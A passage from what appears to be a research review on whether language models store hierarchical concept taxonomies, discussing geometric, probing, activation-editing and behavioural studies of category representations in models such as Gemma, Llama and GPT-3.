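The simplest change would be to ask for categories as well as items. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models have Problem-Solving Capability under Incomplete Information Scenarios?*, had GPT-3.5 list increasingly broad categories for each item in a guessing game. Their example for a dog is household pets, terrestrial mammals and mammals. These categories don't form a strict hierarchy, because household pets include parrots and goldfish, which aren't mammals.

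A researcher would therefore have to check the categories as well as collect them. In separate side branches, the researcher could ask the model whether every A is a B and whether every B is an A. In a taxonomy, only one of the answers should be "yes". The categories should also match the guesses, so if the model's stated category is "stringed instrument", its list shouldn't include a harmonica. Even then, the model might have learned which category names usually go together in text without using them to choose its guesses, so this test is most useful alongside the others.

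### If a flat store passed every test

A defender of the 2023 conclusion could accept that GPT-4 may not store a tree but deny that this matters. Suppose a model has only a flat store of features and a procedure for using it, yet passes all these tests by extending properties to new members, grouping penguins with birds, and correctly judging which categories include which. The defender would say that this model has a taxonomy in every sense that matters for behaviour.

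Rogers and McClelland's *Précis of Semantic Cognition* (2007) describes a small neural network that learned facts from a classic tree of living things, such as that a canary can fly and sing. The network received the eight plants and animals as equally different inputs, and no unit inside it stood for a category such as "bird". After training, it could complete all the facts in the tree, and related items produced similar internal patterns. Language models may learn similarly, since *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) found that models generalized new properties by category after reading only about which invented creatures shared which properties. If so, the word statistics that Nava and Wyart describe might be how a model acquires a taxonomy rather than an alternative to having one.

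Philosophers have made a similar point about beliefs. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, recalls a programmer who said that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description predicted the program's play well, although nothing in its code amounted to that statement. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, attributes to Daniel Dennett the view that beliefs need not be internal states that cause behaviour. If the same holds for taxonomies, passing the tests would be enough for a model to have one.

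Murphy and colleagues add a practical reason to accept this defence, which is that researchers can't test how people store information separately from how they process it. A flat table alone can't explain inferences about a muffelet, but a table plus a procedure that fills in the missing row from other dogs can. It may be impossible to distinguish this combination from a tree using the answers alone.

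The defence is convincing for a model that passes the tests, but the 2023 lists don't show that GPT-4 would pass them. The table of eight objects produces perfectly orderly lists but would fail even a behavioural standard, because none of its categories includes another and a new object would inherit nothing from them. The defender therefore needs evidence of inclusion and inheritance, which orderly narrowing doesn't provide.

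The way a system stores a hierarchy can also affect how quickly it answers, not only what it answers. In one of Murphy and colleagues' experiments, 24 students studied coloured shapes whose features were nested, so that everything dotted was green, everything green was large and everything large was on the left. Nobody told the students about this pattern, but they still judged sentences such as "All dotted things are green" correctly about 72% of the time at the lower levels and 57% at the top. They took longer when the sentence was about a larger group, but not when it skipped a level, which suggests that they recalled individual shapes and checked them.

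In another experiment, students memorised a hierarchy as pairs of invented names. Their response times rose from 3.3 to 5.3 to 6.9 seconds as the number of steps between two names went from one to three, as one would expect if they followed the links one at a time. Correct answers alone would not have shown this difference. Response times don't help with a language model that answers without reasoning, so a researcher would have to look for the difference in the model's activations.

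## Direct tests for concept hierarchies in language models

Researchers have also looked for concept hierarchies without asking for guesses, by examining a model's internal vectors or its answers to questions about categories. A positive result can mean that researchers can recover an item's category from the model, that the categories form a tree, or that the model's answers depend on the categories. Supporting the 2023 claim that GPT-4 relies on a taxonomy requires evidence that the categories form a tree and that GPT-4's answers depend on it.

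### Categories as directions

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a model's computation. The model has a vector, or list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary, and compares it with the final activations to get the token's probability:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

Here λ(x) is the vector of final activations for the text x, and γ(y) is the vector for the token y. Their dot product increases as their directions become more similar.

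If there is a vector for "animal", adding it to λ(x) should make animal words more likely without favouring "dog" over "eagle", because otherwise it would also carry information about the kind of animal. This requires every animal word to have the same dot product with the vector, so the vector represents "cat" and "dog" as animals to the same degree. Park and colleagues scale the vector so that this product equals its squared length, and words for other things should have a product of zero.

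The same reasoning predicts a right angle. The "mammal" vector should consist of the "animal" vector plus a part that distinguishes mammals from other animals. Making a text more about animals shouldn't change which kind of animal it suggests, so the added part should be perpendicular to "animal":

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(mammal) − ℓ(animal)) = 0

The model represents a set of alternatives as a shape with one corner for each member. For example, mammal, bird and fish form a triangle, and the triangle is at right angles to the "animal" vector.

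Park and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2B using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They found largely similar results for nouns in LLaMA-3-8B. Before measuring angles, they "whitened" the token vectors, which removes correlations and makes the vectors vary equally in every direction. The right angles did not appear without this step.

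The researchers estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, then scored the other 30% on a scale where 1 means full membership. These held-out words scored close to 1 for most categories, while random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. Category membership can therefore be recovered from Gemma's token vectors.

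The vectors also showed some evidence of a tree. Categories that are close in WordNet, such as birds and mammals, had similar vectors, and shuffling removed this similarity. The predicted right angles also appeared, but disappeared when the researchers paired a category with a random parent.

Finally, they added the difference between the "animal" and "plant" vectors to λ(x). The log odds of an animal word over a plant word rose by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The average change between reptile and mammal words was only −0.06, although the odds for individual pairs often rose or fell threefold. However, they made this edit after the network had computed λ(x), so its effect follows arithmetically from the token vectors and is the same after any text. The result therefore doesn't show that the model uses these categories to compute an answer.

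### Right angles without a taxonomy

The right angles are weaker evidence than they seem, because the estimation method can produce them. Suppose all word vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The vector for a category of N words then has squared length 1/N, and its dot product with the vector for any of its subcategories is also 1/N. The category's vector is therefore perpendicular to the difference between the two vectors, whatever the words mean.

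Whitening and the size of the space both push real word vectors towards this situation. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically only about 0.02 above or below 0, the value for a right angle. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* makes this objection and supports it with experiments. Nonsense categories of about a hundred random objects produced much the same right angles and shapes as animals did, and so did random, untrained token vectors. Words for joy scored around zero on the "sadness" vector, although one would expect opposites to score below zero.

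Park and colleagues had noticed the problem and published a control for it. They drew a separate 70% of the words for each category, so that some words in the "mammal" sample were missing from the "animal" sample. The right angle disappeared with shuffled vectors but remained with the real ones. (For shuffled vectors, the averages above give a cosine of about −0.19 if the parent has three times as many words as the child.) The test with nonsense categories doesn't overturn this result, because it copies an analysis in which Park and colleagues had used every word.

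But the remaining results are mostly further evidence that membership is recoverable, since the control shows that mammal words missing from the "animal" sample still carry the "animal" component. The same could be true of features that cut across a taxonomy. In the toy model of eight objects, a fork is both a metal thing and a kitchen thing. Suppose "metal" and "kitchen" are perpendicular vectors and metal kitchen things have the sum of the two. Subtracting either vector from the sum leaves the other, which is perpendicular to the one subtracted. Both right angles hold, even though metal kitchen things have two parents and neither contains the other, which a tree doesn't allow. The similarity between siblings is better evidence of a tree, but Park and colleagues compared it only with WordNet's arrangement, not with a rival one.

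Another objection is that the arrangement is real but comes from word statistics. Without using a language model, Nava and Wyart constructed vectors from a simple rule that the association between two words shrinks exponentially with their distance in WordNet. The vectors reproduced Park and colleagues' near-right angles, which largely disappeared when the parents were shuffled. Across thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet, their theory also matched Gemma 2B's token vectors much better than when they shuffled the labels.

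An arrangement that comes from word statistics can still be useful to the model, but it is poor evidence that the model has a procedure for using it.

### Inside the network

Park and colleagues' method works only on the last layer and on words that are single tokens. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) examined earlier layers and multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth". They used hierarchies of places, research topics, people, organisations and organisms, and kept only facts that the model got right in a multiple-choice test. For each level of a hierarchy, they learned a linear map from the activations for an item, such as Osaka, to those for its parent, Japan. Inverting the map gave them a direction for each parent.

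They first checked whether an item's activations matched the direction for its true parent better than any other parent's direction. Then they edited the activations, for example by subtracting the "part of France" direction from the activations for "Paris" and adding the "part of Germany" direction, and checked whether Germany became more probable than France. The table gives the success rates for two of the four models.

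| Hierarchy | Llama 3.1 8B: parent recovered | Llama 3.1 8B: answer changed | Qwen3 14B: parent recovered | Qwen3 14B: answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 70% | 65% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 53% | 12% | 58% | 12% |
| People | 88% | 64% | 85% | 25% |
| Organisations | 96% | 52% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 75% | 53% | 80% | 12% |

The categories are clearly recoverable, and in Llama, editing them often changes the answer. After one edit, Llama called the baseball player Hank Aaron a soccer player, although a similar edit failed to make it call LeBron James a tennis player. The gap between how often a category can be recovered and how often an edit changes the answer is much wider in Qwen3 14B. Directions learned from one hierarchy were still fairly good at recovering parents in another, but edits with them worked far less often, and almost never for some pairs of hierarchies.

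The evidence for a single tree is weaker. Sakata and colleagues read each level with its own map, and the readings can contradict each other. One set of readings placed the dolphin among both the cetaceans and the fish, and another placed the Chinese city of Leping in both India and Eastern Asia. These contradictions may come from the maps rather than the model. The researchers also counted an edit as a success once the new parent became more probable than the old one. In a tree, moving Paris to Germany should also change what follows from Paris being in France and leave Paris in Europe, but their criterion required neither.

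Sakata and colleagues report that the five hierarchies have similar shapes in the models' activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average distance between two hierarchies was 1.88 on their measure, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchy and a set of ordinary nouns. But the hierarchies' vectors had gone through the learned maps, while the nouns' vectors came straight from the activations, so this difference in processing may account for some of the gap.

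This study is stronger because the researchers tested the maps on new branches. For example, they tested on Asia and Africa after training on Europe, the Americas and Oceania. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that shows why this matters. A classifier used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one word names a kind of another. Its accuracy was above 90% when only the broader word was new, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were new. The classifier had apparently learned more about particular words than about the relation between them.

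The layer where a category is easiest to detect may not be the one where it most affects the answer. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports this for numbers grouped by how many digits they have. Editing the category direction in layer 5 of Llama-3-8B changed the model's confidence in telling numbers apart by 0.62. The same kind of edit in layer 23, near where the grouping was clearest, changed it by only 0.06. Edits in random directions had almost no effect in either layer.

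### Passing a property from a category to its members

Questions about invented properties can show whether a model uses categories, because the model can't have read the answers. For example, Rodriguez and colleagues asked four models whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. They used 44 categories and 1,281 kinds of object, and paired each category with equal numbers of members and non-members. Half of the non-members were very similar to the category, such as a bee for birds, and half were very different, such as a cabinet.

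They also searched the activations for the part that carries the answer to "Is this a kind of that?" To test a candidate part, they ran the model on a related pair, such as birds and robins, and copied that part of the activations into a run on an unrelated pair, such as birds and orchids. If the part carries category membership, the answer should change from "no" to "yes". The table shows how often the models' answers followed the taxonomy and how often copying the activations had the expected effect. In the conflicting pairs, the members are unlike their category and the non-members are similar to it. Guessing would score 50%.

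| Model | Answers that follow the taxonomy | Transplant works, all pairs | Transplant works, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 83% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 80% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85% | 85% | 67% |

Category membership clearly affects the answers. On average, the models mostly leaned towards "yes" even for members unlike their category, and towards "no" even for similar non-members, though Llama 3 was an exception for similar non-members. As a control, the researchers replaced "yes" and "no" with the irrelevant words "chart" and "view". The method always did worse with these words, so it can't simply impose any answer.

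The models also favoured "yes" more when an object was more similar to the category (with a correlation of 0.59 to 0.68), and the transplants worked much less well for conflicting pairs. Some of this drop probably reflects the models' own wrong answers, many of which are explained by similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' activations mix membership and similarity. Their study is the most direct evidence that category membership drives a model's answers, but each question concerns only one link between a category and a member, so a model could answer them all without placing robins, birds and animals in a single tree.

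Sobotka and colleagues made the tree themselves. It had three levels of branching and eight invented creatures at the ends, and creatures on the same branch shared invented properties. The researchers mixed sentences about these properties into the further training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The text also gave one creature a property P but never mentioned whether its closest relative had it. They measured how readily the model extended P to that relative, compared with the properties C of more distant creatures:

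advantage = log p(P | relative) − average of log p(C | relative)

The models did favour P, but not when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text. Clustering the creatures by their activations also recovered the exact tree in OLMo 2 1B and almost the exact tree in Pythia 160M, but only after this training. So the models' answers followed the same tree as their activations.

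This supports the idea that a model can acquire a taxonomy from word statistics. However, Sobotka and colleagues did not edit the activations to test whether the arrangement caused the answers, and their training text contained no features that cut across branches. With the same amount of text, larger models generalised less by category, perhaps because they memorised individual facts faster.

In another of their experiments, when the prompt contained enough examples of a different grouping, the models followed that grouping instead of the tree they had learned in training. A reply in a guessing game might have a similar effect. Once told that the hidden item was plastic, GPT-4 may have grouped things by material even if it had also learned a taxonomy of kinds.

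### One model, three tasks

If a model has one stable hierarchy, different tasks should reveal the same one. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. People and GPT-3 listed the features of each item, chose which of two items was more similar to a third, and rated the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. The researchers used each task to estimate the distances between the 30 items. The table shows how well the distances from one task predict those from another, measured as the share of variation explained.

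| Tasks | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | under 50% |
| Choices and ratings | 72% | under 50% |

The human answers were more consistent, even though the feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other answers came from workers in the United States. Suresh and colleagues suggest that a language model may have no stable core of concepts behind its answers.

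The comparison may exaggerate the gap between GPT-3 and people. GPT-3's worst results all involve the ratings, so it may just have been bad at using a numerical scale, and the human figures pool many people's answers, which averages out individual noise. But the 72% for GPT-3's features and choices may overstate how well they agree, because any method that separates tools from reptiles will explain much of the variation. Within those two groups, GPT-3's choices produced a very different arrangement from its feature lists.

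Their feature task also shows how much a written list can omit. GPT-3's lists contained 786 pairings of an item with a feature. When the researchers asked about every possible pairing, it answered "yes" to 7,845. Some of those answers were probably wrong, but distances based on them matched people's much better than distances based on the original lists.

GPT-3 is very old, and nobody seems to have repeated the three-task comparison on newer models. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) still cites the 2023 result as evidence that models' concepts vary with the task. A related test of emotion concepts had the opposite result. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) asks models and people how two emotions differ, and compares their answers with the differences implied by their other judgments. The average correlation reached 0.55 for models but was only 0.06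 for people. Emotions may be a special case, but language models are evidently not always inconsistent between tasks.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also gives some reason to expect more coherence in newer models. It uses concept vectors from models such as LLaMA3-70B to predict people's similarity judgments, categories and feature ratings. The vectors were useful for all three, though they predicted people's odd-one-out choices less well than agreement between people would allow. This suggests that similar information can serve several tasks, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information consistently when it answers.

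### Lists and activations in the same model

No published study appears to have compared a model's top-guess lists with the arrangement of its activations for the same items. Suresh and colleagues came close by comparing GPT-3's checked feature lists with its internal word vectors for the same 30 items, and found that one explained 66% of the variation in the other. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) collects both activations and written answers from models that judge which of two words is closer to a third. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) uses a model's activations while the model asks questions to predict whether it will solve a maths problem, not which answers it is considering.

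The yoga mat games, in which GPT-4's lists came to group objects by material, would be useful to repeat with an open model, whose activations can be examined. If the activations still kept water bottles, toy cars and shoe racks in separate branches after the reply about plastic, the model's lists would be a poor guide to its taxonomy. If the activations had also regrouped by material, the lists would match a real arrangement in the model, but the dialogue would have produced it.
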